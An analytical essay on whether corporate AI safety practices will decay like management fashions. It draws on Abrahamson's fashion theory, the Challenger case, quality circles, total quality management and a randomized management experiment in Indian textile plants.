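# Will corporate AI safety practices follow management fashion cycles?

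## What management fashion is and how company practices end

Over roughly the past decade, AI companies have adopted various measures to stop their systems from causing harm. Many employ safety teams, which study how a model might fail or mislead its users. Developers of the most capable models also publish frontier safety frameworks, which describe how they will test for and manage catastrophic risks. Some companies run a fixed set of tests before they release a model, appoint officers who answer for risk, or let outsiders review their work. Here, "AI safety practice" means any of these measures. Companies adopted most of them before any law required it, and a company can drop a practice it adopted voluntarily.

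Companies have often adopted a management practice with enthusiasm and dropped it within a few years, which gives some reason to doubt that corporate AI safety practices will last. Scholars call one version of this pattern a management fashion, meaning a short-lived shared belief, spread by consultants, gurus, business media and business schools, that a technique is at the leading edge of good management. If AI safety practices rest on such a belief, many of them should disappear when attention turns elsewhere or a new chief executive arrives with other interests. Practices with a firmer basis may outlast the people who started them. Many practices also end for reasons unrelated to fashion, and some end without any announcement.

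### The theory of management fashion

Eric Abrahamson, a management scholar at Columbia University, developed most of the theory of management fashion. Earlier research on how innovations spread had largely assumed that they benefit the organizations that adopt them. In *Managerial Fads and Fashions* (1991), Abrahamson called this assumption a bias and argued that it had obscured the questions of when inefficient practices spread and when organizations reject efficient ones. The second question is more worrying for AI safety, because a safety practice could go out of fashion while it still works.

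*Management Fashion* (Abrahamson, 1996) explains management fashions through two norms that shareholders, employees and others expect managers to follow. The norm of rationality calls for the most efficient means to important ends, and the norm of progress calls for new and better means over time. Often nobody can measure how well a manager meets these norms, because people disagree about which ends matter and cannot tell which means serve those ends best. Managers therefore have to look rational and up to date, which they do by using techniques that the people around them already see that way. A manager who doesn't use those techniques risks losing these people's support.

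This creates a demand that fashion setters meet. They are people and organizations whose business is producing and spreading beliefs about good management. They invent techniques or find them inside companies, pick the ones that seem likely to appeal, and argue for them in books, magazines and seminars. A good argument explains why managers must pursue some goal and why the technique is the best way to reach it. The argument for quality circles, regular meetings at which workers discuss how to improve their product, could be little more than that Japanese firms used them and were beating their competitors.

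In Abrahamson's account, fashion setters compete to predict what managers will want. Managers often want help with a real problem, such as foreign competition, so it would be wrong to see them as dupes. A fashion can also have evidence behind it. For example, solid research supported job enrichment, a fashion for giving workers more varied and responsible tasks.

Beliefs about which management technique is best keep changing because of the norm of progress, the expectation that management should advance. If managers agreed for thirty years that one technique was best, management would not seem to improve, so a technique loses standing as it ages, even if nobody has found a fault in it. Companies with high reputations also adopt a technique partly to stand out, and once companies with lower reputations have copied them, the leaders need something else. Old techniques can return after a long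 enough absence. Abrahamson counted three rises and falls in the number of articles on employee stock ownership between 1914 and 1986. Quality circles rose and fell faster. In one survey he cites, more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted them in the 1980s had dropped them by 1987.

The theory only partly fits AI safety. Outsiders cannot easily tell a careful AI developer from a careless one, which makes it valuable to look careful. But the theory also depends on there being suppliers who gain when one technique replaces another. Consultants who sell AI governance programs may be such suppliers. Many other promoters of AI safety practices are researchers, company staff and public officials who want particular practices to last and have no obvious interest in replacing them.

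Abrahamson also warned, in a footnote, that not every rise and fall in a technique's use is a fashion. A regulator may require a technique and later withdraw the requirement, or the problem a technique helped with may go away. Either can produce the same hump-shaped curve as a fashion, without any fashion setter. With safety practices, it is especially hard to tell whether the problem has gone away, because nothing happens when prevention works, and from inside the company that looks much the same as a danger that has passed.

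### How a practice fades, changes or stays

The most obvious way for a practice to end is abandonment, when a company stops using it and says so, or removes the team or rule behind it. Abandonment is also the easiest ending to count, so surveys and news reports probably overstate its share of all endings. When a practice fades or changes in other ways, part of it remains.

Decoupling means that a policy stays on paper while daily work, or the results, no longer match it. The idea comes from the sociologists Meyer and Rowan (1977). *Institutionalized Organizations* argued that organizations adopt many of their offices, programs and written policies because law, public opinion and the professions expect a proper organization to have them. Having them brings legitimacy and money whether or not they help with the work. But general rules often fit particular jobs badly, and close checking would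 document the mismatch. Organizations therefore keep the formal structure but let the work depart from it. They leave tasks to professionals with little oversight, set vague goals, and avoid collecting data on results. In one of the article's examples, hospitals treat patients but try to ignore information about cure rates. Inspection becomes ceremonial, and the organization keeps running because people generally assume that everyone is acting in good faith. Meyer and Rowan insisted that this is not fraud, since committed staff often work hard behind the scenes to make things come out right.

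The article is a theoretical argument with illustrations, so it doesn't measure how often companies decouple policy from work. Meyer and Rowan expected work to follow policy more closely where customers can judge the output than where they can't, as with schools. Much AI safety work is closer to the case of schools. A customer can find out in an afternoon whether a model writes usable code, but has almost no way to find out whether its developer's risk assessment was any good. A decoupled practice may also last a very long time, because it earns the company approval and takes little effort to maintain. A safety policy that is still on a company's website after ten years is therefore weak evidence that anyone follows it.

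Drift means that a practice loosens by small steps, each of which seems acceptable at the time. The best-known study is sociologist Diane Vaughan's *The Challenger Launch Decision*, about the space shuttle that broke apart after launch in January 1986 when an O-ring, a rubber seal in a booster rocket, failed. Vaughan concluded that the disaster came from a mistake rather than the misconduct others had seen. Engineers had noticed unexpected erosion of the O-rings on earlier flights, studied it, judged it tolerable and flew again, and each time the shuttle returned safely. In *System Effects*, Vaughan explains that an early decision that succeeds becomes a precedent for later ones, and a departure from the standard comes to look normal. This is called the normalization of deviance. NASA's own safety staff could do little about it because they depended on the agency for money and authority and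 could not run independent tests. An outside safety panel had more independence but inspected only occasionally. By the last flight, the burden of proof was in effect on the people who wanted to wait. Engineers warned about the cold but lacked the data to persuade managers that a launch was unsafe, according to Columbia Magazine's *How the Challenger Disaster Became a Case Study*.

Drift differs from decoupling in what the people involved believe. NASA's staff thought they had followed all the rules and had therefore done everything possible for safety. Their sense of what the rules allowed had shifted, and they saw no gap between policy and practice.

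Relabeling means that a practice continues in substance under a new name or in another department. After Challenger, NASA set up a headquarters office of "Safety, Reliability and Quality Assurance", which it later renamed "Safety and Mission Assurance". Someone who tracked only names would conclude that one practice had ended and another had begun. They could just as easily miss the end of a practice that kept its name but lost its staff and powers. Judging whether a practice survived a change of name requires comparing its tasks, people, budget and, above all, authority to stop something before and after the change.

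The opposite outcome is entrenchment, in which a practice continues without its first sponsor because rules, budgets, staff or outsiders now depend on it. *Clashing Fashions and Institutions* (Abrahamson, Chang and colleagues, 2015) gives examples of both outcomes. More than a century ago, some employers set up company churches and "sociological departments", which soon went out of fashion. Employee vacations came from the same wave of ideas but lasted, and hardly anyone now thinks of them as a management technique.

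Popularity is a poor guide to how long a practice will last. Aksom (2021), in *Deinstitutionalization revisited*, separates practices that are merely widespread from those that people take for granted. Managers keep reassessing the merely widespread ones and replace them when something better seems available. They do not reassess the practices they take for granted, so these can outlast their usefulness. Aksom claims that nobody can dislodge a practice that is truly taken for granted, whereas Christine Oliver argued in 1992 that functional, political and social pressures can wear down even such practices. Aksom's claim is hard to test, because whenever a company drops a practice, a defender can reply that the company never truly took it for granted.

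Entrenchment in the sense used here avoids that circle, because one can check for it in advance by looking for a statute, a budget line, staff whose careers depend on the practice, or an insurer or customer who asks for it. A practice may also become permanent by proving that it works. *A historical perspective on fad adoption and abandonment* (Phillips Carson, Lanier and colleagues, 1999) holds that a fad can prove effective in so many different settings that it should no longer be called a fad. That route looks slow for AI safety practices, because it is hard to show that a practice prevented a disaster.

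### Telling fashion from its rivals

If fashion explains why a practice spread and then ended, companies should have adopted it largely by imitating other companies. They should also have dropped it once it lost attention, even though the problem it addressed remained, and replaced it with a newer technique.

*Modeling Reputational and Informational Influences in Threshold Models of Bandwagon Innovation Diffusion* (Rosenkopf and Abrahamson, 1999) contrasts two accounts of why organizations adopt new practices. In "efficient-choice" theories, organizations respond to information about whether a practice is profitable. In "fad" theories, that information is missing or too ambiguous to use, so they look at how many others have adopted the practice and how well regarded those adopters are. In the paper's model, each organization has a threshold, which is the amount of social pressure needed to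 overcome its reluctance. Organizations with no reluctance adopt first. Each round of adoption increases the pressure on the rest, and the process continues until the pressure is too weak to move anyone else. Such bandwagons occurred in the model even when adopters' bad experiences became public knowledge.

Real cases often mix the two accounts. Rosenkopf and Abrahamson review the example of the multidivisional company, which gives each line of business its own management. From the 1940s to the 1960s, the companies that adopted this structure tended to be diversified ones, which had the administrative problem it solves. After that, adoption was no longer linked to diversification. Later adopters apparently had some other reason, quite possibly the example of their peers. Evidence that late adopters copied a practice therefore does not show that it was useless to the early ones.

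Each of the main rival explanations should leave different traces.

| Explanation | What sets off the exit | What else one should find |
|---|---|---|
| Fashion | Attention moves elsewhere while the problem remains | Companies copied one another at the start, and a newer technique fills the gap |
| Cost and competition | Budgets shrink, or a rival gains by doing without the practice | Expensive parts go first and cheap parts stay; nothing new need follow |
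| Learning | Evidence shows that the practice failed or that the problem has gone | The company can produce the evidence, and it keeps the parts that worked |
| Change of leader | The sponsor leaves or a new chief arrives | One company drops the practice while similar companies keep it |
| Withdrawn enforcement | A government repeals a rule or stops enforcing it | Companies under the rule leave at about the same time, and companies elsewhere do not |

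NASA after Challenger is a useful case for trying the test. A presidential commission called for a safety office with independent funding and direct authority over all safety staff. NASA created the office but, Vaughan reports, left each space center with a safety organization that answered to the center's director and was funded by the activities it oversaw. Funding rose at first. Then budgets fell, a new administrator, Daniel Goldin, brought in smaller programs under the slogan "faster, better, cheaper", and NASA cut its safety staff again. In 2003 the agency lost a second shuttle, Columbia, after years of treating strikes by loose foam as routine, much as it had once treated O-ring erosion.

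The problem had clearly not gone away, so the healthy kind of learning cannot explain the decay. Nor did NASA imitate other organizations. The slogan somewhat resembles a fashion, and it did arrive with a new leader, but cost explains the most, and the pressure to cut came more from the White House and Congress than from within NASA. A run of successful flights also contributed by making the cuts look reasonable. Vaughan says that ordinary forgetting is the usual explanation for this kind of decay, but that nobody can know how much it contributed here. The case is limited as evidence because people have studied it so closely only because it ended in disaster, and Vaughan concedes that hindsight hides any mistakes the reforms prevented.

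In most cases the test can do little more than rank the causes, because they affect one another. A new chief executive may bring in whatever technique is in fashion, and budget cuts tend to fall on programs that people have lost interest in. In AI, it will usually be hardest to establish whether the problem remains, because people disagree about how large the danger was in the first place.

### The yearly drop rate

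Studies of different practices cover different lengths of time, and raw losses over three years and over twenty do not compare. The yearly drop rate puts them on one scale. It is the constant share of remaining practices lost each year that would produce the observed loss. If a share S is left after t years, the rate is

1 − S^(1/t)

Suppose 100 companies set up a safety committee and 59 still have one five years later. Then S is 0.59, its fifth root is about 0.90, and the yearly drop rate is about 10%. If 81 companies still had a committee after two years, the yearly rate would also be 10%, although a loss of 19 seems much milder than a loss of 41.

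A constant rate doesn't show when or why companies dropped their committees. The figure would be 10% whether the 41 companies dropped theirs gradually or all in the fifth year, after a government repealed a rule. It also depends on what counts as a committee. Most surveys count one that still exists but no longer meets as surviving, while one that continues under another name may be counted as a loss.

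Some evidence suggests that a management technique's risk of disappearing changes considerably as it ages. Abrahamson and colleagues tracked 579 techniques in a database of business articles from 1971 to 2012, and counted each as disappearing in the year of its last article. The risk rose with age, peaked at around 18 years and then fell. They estimated it at 7.87% a year for the first 12 years, 14.00% for the next 12 and 6.34% after that. They think that fashion drives the early rise, as suppliers push replacements, and that habit protects the techniques that survive it.

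The shape of that curve is more reliable than its height. The percentages are baselines from a model that adjusts for how much people were writing about each technique. In the raw data, only 122 labels disappeared over 17,717 technique-years, or about 0.7% a year. Labels can also stay in print long after enthusiasm fades. Business process reengineering, a 1990s fashion for redesigning a company's work from scratch, counts as alive for 21 years because articles about it still appeared in 2012. But an earlier study of 25 techniques found that article counts moved with companies' reported use, so the measure has some value. Most AI safety practices are less than 12 years old. If they follow a similar curve, a low drop rate so far is poor evidence about the next decade.

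## Quality circles and total quality management

Abrahamson's main example of a management fashion is the quality circle, which American companies took up in large numbers around 1980. A circle usually had about 6 to 12 members, who met regularly and learned some statistics and techniques for working as a group. They picked a problem in their own work area, such as a recurring defect, worked out a fix and presented it to managers, who decided whether to adopt it.

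Lawler and Mohrman (1985), who had studied many circle programs, explain in *Quality Circles After the Fad* that companies copied circles mainly because of Japan's success. Japanese cars, steel and electronics were winning American customers, and the press and many academics credited Japanese management, including circles. Circles were also easy to buy, since consulting firms sold a standard package of training and instructions for a fixed price. A company could start with a few groups and see how they did. Managers gave up no authority, because circles could not make decisions. In several of the companies studied, the chief executive had seen a television program or read a magazine article about circles and told the personnel department to start a few.

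American companies copied only part of the Japanese quality circle. Japanese circles emphasized statistical quality control more and often met on employees' own time, and everyone in the company usually received a bonus based on the company's results.

### How many companies adopted circles and dropped them

The most reliable of the main figures on quality circles comes from a 1982 New York Stock Exchange survey, which found circles in 44% of companies with more than 500 employees. Nearly three in four of those programs had started after 1980. This means about 33% of the companies had started circles since then, which agrees with Abrahamson's statement that nearly a third of such organizations reported adopting them between 1980 and 1982. However, the companies reported their own adoption, and one with a few trial circles presumably counted the same as one with hundreds.

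The second figure, that 90% of the Fortune 500 adopted circles, is an estimate by Lawler and Mohrman, who said that no hard data existed. The online version of their article omits the percent sign, so it reads "over 90 of" the Fortune 500. But 90 companies would be only 18% of the list, which is hard to believe when 44% of all companies with more than 500 employees had circles.

The most important figure here, that more than 80% of the Fortune 500 companies that adopted quality circles had dropped them by 1987, is hard to check. Abrahamson takes it from a 1988 survey by Castorina and Wood and does not say how many companies responded or what counted as abandoning a program.

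If the figure is right, at most 20% of the programs were left. If they started in 1982, five years had passed, so the yearly drop rate is 1 − 0.20^(1/5), or about 28%. If they started in 1980, seven years had passed, and the rate is about 20%. At those rates, half the programs disappear within two to three years. Companies that started later had less time to drop their programs, so including them would raise the rate.

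A British study gives a similar result. *Quality Circles in the UK* followed 27 companies with some of the country's earliest programs, first contacting them in 1981 and surveying them again in the spring of 1985. By then 40% of the programs were clearly still running, which implies a yearly drop rate of about 20%. The sample is tiny and leaves out any program that had failed before 1981, but it suggests that the American figure isn't very far off.

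Both numbers depend on classing each program as either surviving or failed, which is too simple. *Factors Which Influence the Success of Quality Circle Programmes* (1985), based on four British surveys, found no clear line between the two, and noted that circles often seemed to restart once labor conditions had settled. Lawler and Mohrman also found a few companies that had used circles for more than ten years, letting them lapse and restarting them when a new product or technology was introduced. A survey taken while such a company's circles had lapsed would have counted it as a dropout.

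### Who promoted circles and who turned against them

The number of articles about quality circles in a large business database rose sharply in the early 1980s, fell after 1983 and was back at its old level by 1986. Abrahamson also found much the same rise and fall in the thickness of the volumes that the International Association of Quality Circles, a group of practitioners and consultants, published after its yearly meetings. Attention therefore peaked some years before the 1987 count of abandoned programs. Fashion theory predicts that order, but writers may also have lost interest because they were hearing about failures before any survey recorded them.

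Abrahamson and Gregory Fairchild examined writing about quality circles in a 1999 article on the life cycle of the fashion. They found that different kinds of promoters started, continued and stopped promoting them at different times, and that these differences help explain how long a fashion lasts. Writing about circles was emotional, enthusiastic and poorly reasoned during the upswing, then became calmer, better argued and more qualified in the decline. Abrahamson and Fairchild call the result superstitious learning, because the business world changed its mind about circles without having reasoned carefully about them while they were becoming popular.

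Trade press articles took both tones. *Quality Circle a Tool for the 80s* said that failures were infrequent and usually came from installing circles too fast or improperly. Nearly any bad result could be explained this way without faulting the technique. *Caution Quality Circles Ahead* warned that circles only looked simple, and that American programs were already having trouble with management support and union participation. Spell (1999), in *Where do management fashions come from, and how long do they stay?*, traced five fashions, including quality circles, and found that they appeared in the popular press before they reached academic journals. Academics, who are best placed to test a technique, may therefore start publishing on it only after many companies have adopted it.

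### What went wrong inside the companies

Lawler and Mohrman watched programs fail for reasons that had little to do with press coverage, so loss of attention cannot be the whole explanation. The early stages usually went well, since most people enjoy solving problems together. Trouble began when a circle presented its ideas to middle managers, who had played no part in producing them. Some managers resisted and others did nothing. In a few companies, top management ordered middle managers to accept every early suggestion, which made them more hostile to later ones. Even approved ideas were often not carried out, because nobody had set aside the necessary money and staff time.

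Programs that got past this point ran into difficulties caused by their own success. The circles ran out of easy problems to solve. Members asked for a share of the savings, and employees outside the circles resented the hours members spent in meetings. Training costs rose as programs grew, and executives who checked the early savings often found them smaller than first estimated. Circles then met less often, managers cut budgets, and people who had always disliked the program began to say so. Lawler and Mohrman concluded in 1985 that few companies would keep circles for long.

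British companies reported similar problems. *The Extent of and Reasons for Quality Circle Failures* (Dale, 1984) lists rejection by top management and unions, layoffs and restructuring, staff turnover, uncooperative middle managers, and circle leaders who could not find time to organize meetings.

Fashion explains why companies adopted quality circles better than why they dropped them. Companies copied one another and Japan, and a newer technique soon replaced circles, as one would expect of a fashion. But many companies also found that circles saved less than promised, which was a sensible reason to drop them.

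Managers could close quality circles without reorganizing anything else, because the circles stood outside the normal chain of command and could only make recommendations. An AI safety team that can only advise the people building a product is in much the same position. Lawler and Mohrman found just one company that had tried to turn its circles into something permanent. It put every work group in a plant into a circle, gave the circles a broad mandate, and kept them meeting weekly after their first ideas ran out. The meetings gradually became ordinary staff meetings where the groups set goals and reviewed their performance.

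### What total quality management left behind

Total quality management came next, and it tried to make quality the job of the whole company, not just a few volunteer groups. It became very popular in the United States in the 1980s, but by the mid-1990s the business press rarely mentioned it. *Nobody Ever Gets Credit for Fixing Problems that Never Happened* (Repenning and Sterman, 2001) cites surveys in which it fell from the third most used management tool in 1993 to 14th in 1999. Fewer than 10% of the 1,000 largest American companies had a well-developed program.

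Yet they also cite several careful studies in which companies that seriously committed to total quality management outperformed their competitors. Those companies may have been better run to begin with, so the studies don't show how much the methods contributed. If the methods did work, companies rejected a useful practice, which Abrahamson warned in 1991 can happen.

Quality circles and total quality management were also part of a longer series of management techniques. They came after management by objectives and job enrichment, and before business process reengineering. Between 1971 and 2000, business periodicals published more than 12,000 articles on these five techniques. Some words in the articles' abstracts, such as "efficiency" and "monitor", describe work as a process to measure and control. Others, such as "commitment" and "belonging", concern how employees think and feel. The ratio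 of the first kind to the second was 2.3 to 1 for management by objectives. It fell to 1.2 for job enrichment and then rose with each later technique, to 1.3 for quality circles, 1.8 for total quality management and 2.2 for reengineering.

Each technique also came with new vocabulary. Techniques next to each other in the sequence shared fewer words than those further apart, which would have helped each one look new. The pattern suggests that a series of short-lived fashions can add up to a lasting change of direction. But four rising numbers are weak evidence of a trend, and they measure what people wrote, which may differ from what companies did. The direction isn't reassuring either, because the language moved away from employees' concerns and back toward control and output.

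Several parts of the quality movement outlived its popularity. One is statistical process control, in which workers measure samples of their output and intervene when the results fall outside the range expected of a stable process. According to *Quality initiatives*, an evaluation of such programs, Ford helped revive interest in the technique by revising its quality standard to require evidence of what production processes could achieve, both in its own plants and at its suppliers. European companies began applying it in earnest in 1984, and it was still in good use across a range of processes when the evaluation appeared. Customer requirements also supported certification under ISO 9001, an international standard for quality management. Brahm, Loch and Poblete (2025), in *Overshooting of (Useful) Cultural Practices*, note that certification became necessary for doing business with governments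 and large companies. A supplier whose customers ask for a certificate cannot drop the practice just because its managers lose interest.

How much a company must change to adopt a practice also seems to matter. In *Fad, fashion and fit*, Dale, Elkjaer and colleagues (2001) say that a practice "fits" once it has become part of normal operating procedures. For quality circles to fit, many European companies would have had to reward groups instead of individuals, judge senior managers on how well they supported groups, and share management information with the shop floor. Statistical process control might require less change, but Dale and colleagues could not firmly place it on their own scale from fad to fit, so their comparison is more an informed judgment than a measurement.

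Other parts continued under new names. Repenning and Sterman note that the core methods of statistical control became "six sigma", and that a former quality circle might now be called a "high-performance work team". *Quality initiatives* also finds that circles survive in other kinds of teams. The 80% exit figure therefore overstates how much of the practice disappeared, although nobody seems to have measured by how much.

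Quality circles had more institutional support in Japan. Ogawa (2022) describes specialized journals, training programs, promotional organizations, conferences, and regional branches through which companies shared methods. The United States also had an association and yearly meetings, but the association's proceedings shrank as the fashion faded. A professional body apparently does little to sustain a practice if its members belong only because the practice is popular.

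### Why companies starve prevention

Repenning and Sterman offer an explanation for the collapse of improvement programs that doesn't depend on fashion. They based it on more than a dozen detailed case studies in industries including cars, chemicals, oil and semiconductors. In their model, a factory's usable output equals the hours people work multiplied by what the process yields per hour, which they call its capability. An extra hour of work raises output once, while an hour spent on maintenance, training or removing the cause of a defect can, after a delay, raise the yield of every later hour. Capability also decays without maintenance.

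The trap then closes in steps:

1. Output falls short of the target, and managers press people to produce more.
2. People cut their breaks and work longer. When that isn't enough, they take time from maintenance, training and improvement.
3. Output rises at once, because neglected machines and procedures take a while to deteriorate.
4. Managers see the rise but not the shortcuts, and conclude that people had been slacking and that pressure works.
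5. Capability declines, output falls short again, and managers apply more pressure. Even less time remains for improvement than before.

The fourth step makes it hard for managers to learn from experience. Suppose a team needs six more productive hours per person each week. People get two by cutting breaks and take the other four from improvement work. Their manager sees a gain of six hours and overestimates the effect of the pressure by a factor of three. When the damage appears months later, the manager is unlikely to suspect that the pressure caused it.

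Rewards reinforce the cycle. The article takes its title from a car company engineer's complaint that nobody ever gets credit for fixing problems that never happened. Companies promote people who rescue late projects, and those people promote others like themselves, so over time senior management fills up with people who rose by handling emergencies.

A new improvement program is unlikely to succeed in such a company. If people do make time for it, output dips before it rises, so managers decide that the method has failed and look for another. From the outside this looks like a fashion cycle, and employees call each new program the "flavor of the month". But switching methods doesn't solve the underlying problem, which is the same every time.

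Two companies that Repenning and Sterman describe escaped, at least for a while. In 1991 the chemical company Du Pont found that it spent 10 to 30% more on maintenance, relative to the value of its plants, than the industry's leaders, while its plants ran 10 to 15% less of the time. A team led by the manager Winston Ledet built a game in which employees ran a simulated plant and saw that preventive maintenance raised costs before it lowered them. Direct maintenance costs fell by an average of 20% at plants that joined the program, and rose by 7% at 23 comparable plants that didn't. Plants weren't assigned to the program at random, so the keener ones may have joined. Despite the program's success, company-wide cost cutting took people away and limited its expansion, and Ledet took early retirement.

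Ledet then worked with a BP refinery in Lima, Ohio, where an equipment specialist, a training supervisor and an engineer had championed the same approach. Maintenance costs rose by 30% in the first six months, but managers had played the game and expected that. In 1996 BP put the refinery up for sale and, when no acceptable buyer appeared, announced that it would close. The program survived BP's decision to leave, probably because 80% of employees had taken part and those who stayed saw it as their best chance of keeping their jobs. The average time between pump failures eventually rose from 12 months to 58, and in 1998 another company bought the refinery and kept it open. This is only one refinery, and it makes a good story partly because it ended well.

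AI safety work has the same problem with credit, and the problem is worse in one respect. A factory that neglects maintenance eventually produces less, so even a manager who cares only about output has a reason to resume it. A company that skips a safety test may ship its model sooner and never lose sales, unless the test would have caught something serious.

### Practices that spread too far

Companies can also do too much of a good thing. Brahm and colleagues model how a useful practice spreads within a company beyond the point where it helps. Employees copy colleagues who seem to be doing well, and a practice can make someone look good in two ways, by improving their work and by giving them status. Let Π be the gain in performance, e the extra effort, s the status, and c the rate at which the benefit thins out as less suitable users join. When only some employees end up adopting, the share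 who do is

1/2 + (Π − e + s) / 2c

whereas the share that would be best for the company is

1/2 + (Π − e) / 4c

In one of their examples, Π is 0.8, e is 0.6, s is 0.2 and c is 0.8. Then 75% of employees adopt the practice, although the best share is about 56%. Status accounts for only part of the excess. With s at zero, adoption would still reach about 63%, because people who join don't consider that they reduce the benefit for everyone else.

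Practices can also become too elaborate, because whoever adds the next refinement gains status from it. Brahm and colleagues apply both ideas to quality management. General Electric required six sigma certification for promotion and awarded experts colored "belts". The methods spread from factories, where they worked, into research and product development, where the emphasis on reducing variation discouraged new ideas. Brahm and colleagues see the progression from quality circles to total quality management to six sigma as growing sophistication, while Repenning and Sterman saw mostly old ideas with new acronyms. Both descriptions can be partly true, since a method may keep its core while adding training, paperwork and ranks.

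The model explains overuse better than it explains abandonment, and the paper leaves empirical testing to later work. It suggests that more elaborate versions of the methods reached fewer companies, but gives no counts. Its explanation of why managers let the methods spread into research, when the harm was probably known, is presented as only a guess.

They advise continually checking whether a practice is still worthwhile in each place it is used. This applies to safety reviews too. A review that catches dangerous failures in a company's most capable model may do nothing useful for a minor change to a billing page. If a company requires it for both, staff will reasonably start to see it as bureaucracy, and a new chief executive who wants to cut costs may not bother to distinguish the useful reviews from the rest.

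## Management practices in Indian textile plants after managers changed

American companies adopted quality circles partly because they were in fashion, so it is hard to tell how many they would have dropped anyway. An experiment with textile firms near Mumbai, India, avoids much of this problem because researchers randomly chose which firms got intensive help with new practices. *Does Management Matter?*, by Bloom, Eifert and colleagues, reported the early results. The researchers stopped observing the firms in 2011 and returned in 2017, and *Do Management Interventions Last?*, by Bloom, Mahajan and colleagues (2018), describes what they found.

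The experiment involved 28 plants in 17 firms that wove cotton fabric. The firms had about 270 employees on average, and the families that owned them also managed them. From 2008 to 2010 an international consulting firm tried to introduce 38 practices that are standard in American, European and Japanese factories. The practices covered factory operations, quality control, inventory, staff management, and sales and orders. Most were simple, such as monitoring defects daily. Of the plants chosen for intensive help, 93% already recorded defects in their cloth, but only 29% monitored them daily, and none had a standard way of acting on the records.

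The researchers randomly assigned 11 firms to treatment and 6 to a control group. Consultants spent a month studying 14 plants in the treated firms and 6 in the control firms, and gave each plant a list of recommendations. They then spent four more months in the 14 treated plants, helping managers set up the practices and adjust them until employees could run them. Another eight plants in the same firms got no consulting.

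By 2011 the treated plants had gone from using 25% of the management practices to using 60%, and the control plants from 28% to 40%. The changes raised productivity in the treated plants by 17% in the first year, and the researchers estimated that annual profits roughly doubled, rising by about $325,000 per plant.

### What was left in 2017

All 17 firms agreed to take part again, though one was closing because its owner had died and no close male relative could take over. Two other treated plants had merged into sister plants, so the comparison covers 11 of the original 14 treated plants. The share of practices these plants used had fallen from 60% to 46%, a loss of 40% of their original gain. The control plants' share had fallen from 40% to 32%, a loss of about two-thirds of their gain.

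Every treated plant had improved by 2011, but all of them later declined. This does not fit the theory, often associated with Toyota, that good management starts a cycle of continuous improvement. Before going back, the researchers and consultants had guessed on average that the treated plants would be using 40% of the practices, but the actual decline was milder. The common belief at one leading consulting firm was that such changes last about three years.

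Bloom and colleagues conclude that, after adjusting for where each plant started, the treated plants kept a steady lead of about 20 percentage points over the control plants. The unadjusted averages suggest that the lead narrowed from 20 points to 14, but there are too few plants to be sure of either result. By 2017, the treated firms also had 51% more looms per employee than one would expect from the control firms. The researchers estimated from this that output per worker was 35% higher, although they lacked the budget to measure output directly.

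According to the paper's summary, the plants had dropped about half of the practices they adopted, which is more than the 40% loss. The difference probably comes from practices that plants added later. Between 2011 and 2017, the treated plants dropped 16.7% of all the practices checked and added 2.6%, for a net loss of about 14 percentage points. The original gain was 35 points, so the drops alone equal about half of it, and the net loss equals about 40%.

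If half of the practices remained after nine years, plants dropped an average of 7.4% of their remaining practices each year (1 − 0.5^(1/9)). Over eight years, the period the researchers use, the rate is 8.3%. Counting practices added later lowers the rate to about 6%.

All of these rates are far below the 20 to 28% a year estimated for quality circles, but the Indian study counts dropped practices, while surveys of quality circles count companies that ended a whole program. A plant that had dropped half of its new practices would probably still have counted as keeping its program in such a survey.

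### Why plants dropped practices

The consultants asked directors and plant managers why they had dropped each practice. The table shows each answer as a share of all practices checked, for the plants the consultants had worked with or studied.

| Stated reason for dropping a practice | Treated plants | Control plants |
|---|---|---|
| A new plant manager arrived | 9.9% | 1.8% |
| Directors had less time for the plant | 3.9% | 3.6% |
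| The firm decided the practice wasn't worth having | 2.9% | 5.3% |
| All reasons | 16.7% | 10.7% |

In the treated plants, a new manager was the reason for about 59% of the dropped practices, or very roughly 40 out of 70. Directors ran short of time mostly because they were busy with finance, marketing or the family's other businesses, such as real estate. Only about one in six of the dropped practices was abandoned because it was judged not to help. In the control plants, which had received advice but little help in following it, this was the most common reason.

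People may misremember why a practice ended, and a director who let one lapse could blame the old manager or the new one. Bloom and colleagues therefore also compared plants that had changed managers with plants that hadn't. Among treated plants, the share of practices used fell about 10 percentage points more in those that had changed managers. Among control plants, the difference was 3.5 points, too small to distinguish from zero. This supports the stated reasons, though plants may also change managers because something else is going wrong.

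Bloom and colleagues suggest that new managers did more damage in the treated plants because the practices were too recent to have become established norms. That is plausible, but it doesn't explain the results in the treated firms' other plants, which had received no consulting. The firms' directors had copied many of the practices from the treated plants to these ones, so the practices there were at least as new. Yet these plants dropped only 0.6% of practices because of a new manager, and in 2017 they were using 47%, slightly more than the treated plants. The researchers found no significant difference in how often managers changed. One possible explanation is that a practice depends less on the plant manager when the owners brought it in themselves. With nine such plants, the difference could also be luck.

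Practices spread easily between plants in the same firm, but hardly at all between the firms in the study. No control firm reported learning anything from a treated firm. A firm's directors owned all of its plants, so they could see the results of a practice in one and order it in the next. A rival would first have had to hear that the practice worked, and these firms were reluctant to share financial data even with the researchers. No one was promoting the practices to the whole industry, as consultants and the press had promoted quality circles.

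### Which practices lasted

Practices that many plants had used before the experiment were more likely to last than unusual ones. Beyond that, the pattern was uneven.

| Practice | Plants that adopted it | Plants that later dropped it |
|---|---|---|
| Recording defects by type | 20 | 0 |
| Tracking the age of yarn stock | 11 | 0 |
| Preventive maintenance of machines | 10 | 0 |
| Checking daily why machines had stopped | 13 | 1 |
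| Daily meetings about production efficiency | 19 | 3 |
| Checking defects daily | 16 | 6 |
| Analyzing defects and planning a response | 14 | 7 |
| Daily meetings about defects | 13 | 7 |
| Displaying procedures for quality supervisors | 11 | 10 |

Notices on the wall were the least likely to last. Practices that needed managers' attention every day also tended to lapse, unless they helped keep the machines running. Preventive maintenance lasted in every plant, which is surprising because the factories that Repenning and Sterman studied readily neglected it. In the Indian plants it had quickly reduced breakdowns, so managers could see the benefit.

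The defect figures are the most worrying for AI safety. Every plant that began recording defects by type kept doing so, but half of those that began analyzing defects and planning a response stopped. An AI company could likewise keep logging its models' dangerous behavior long after people had stopped meeting to decide what to do about it.

### What happens when a chief executive leaves

The Indian firms mostly changed plant managers while the owning families stayed in charge, so the experiment is weak evidence about what a new chief executive does. The closest evidence on that comes from large public companies, and researchers disagree about how to interpret it.

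Bertrand and Schoar (2003), in *Managing with Style*, followed just over 500 senior executives who had worked at two or more large American companies for at least three years each. They first estimated how much of the variation in company policies was explained by the company, the year and the company's financial condition. They then added a term for each executive to see whether, for example, research spending moved in the same direction wherever that person went. The added terms explained, on average, a little over four percentage points more of the variation. For overhead costs as a share of sales, which they used as a measure of cost cutting, adding the chief executives' terms raised the share explained from 46% to 83%. A chief executive with a habit of cutting overhead might target a safety team early because it brings in no revenue.

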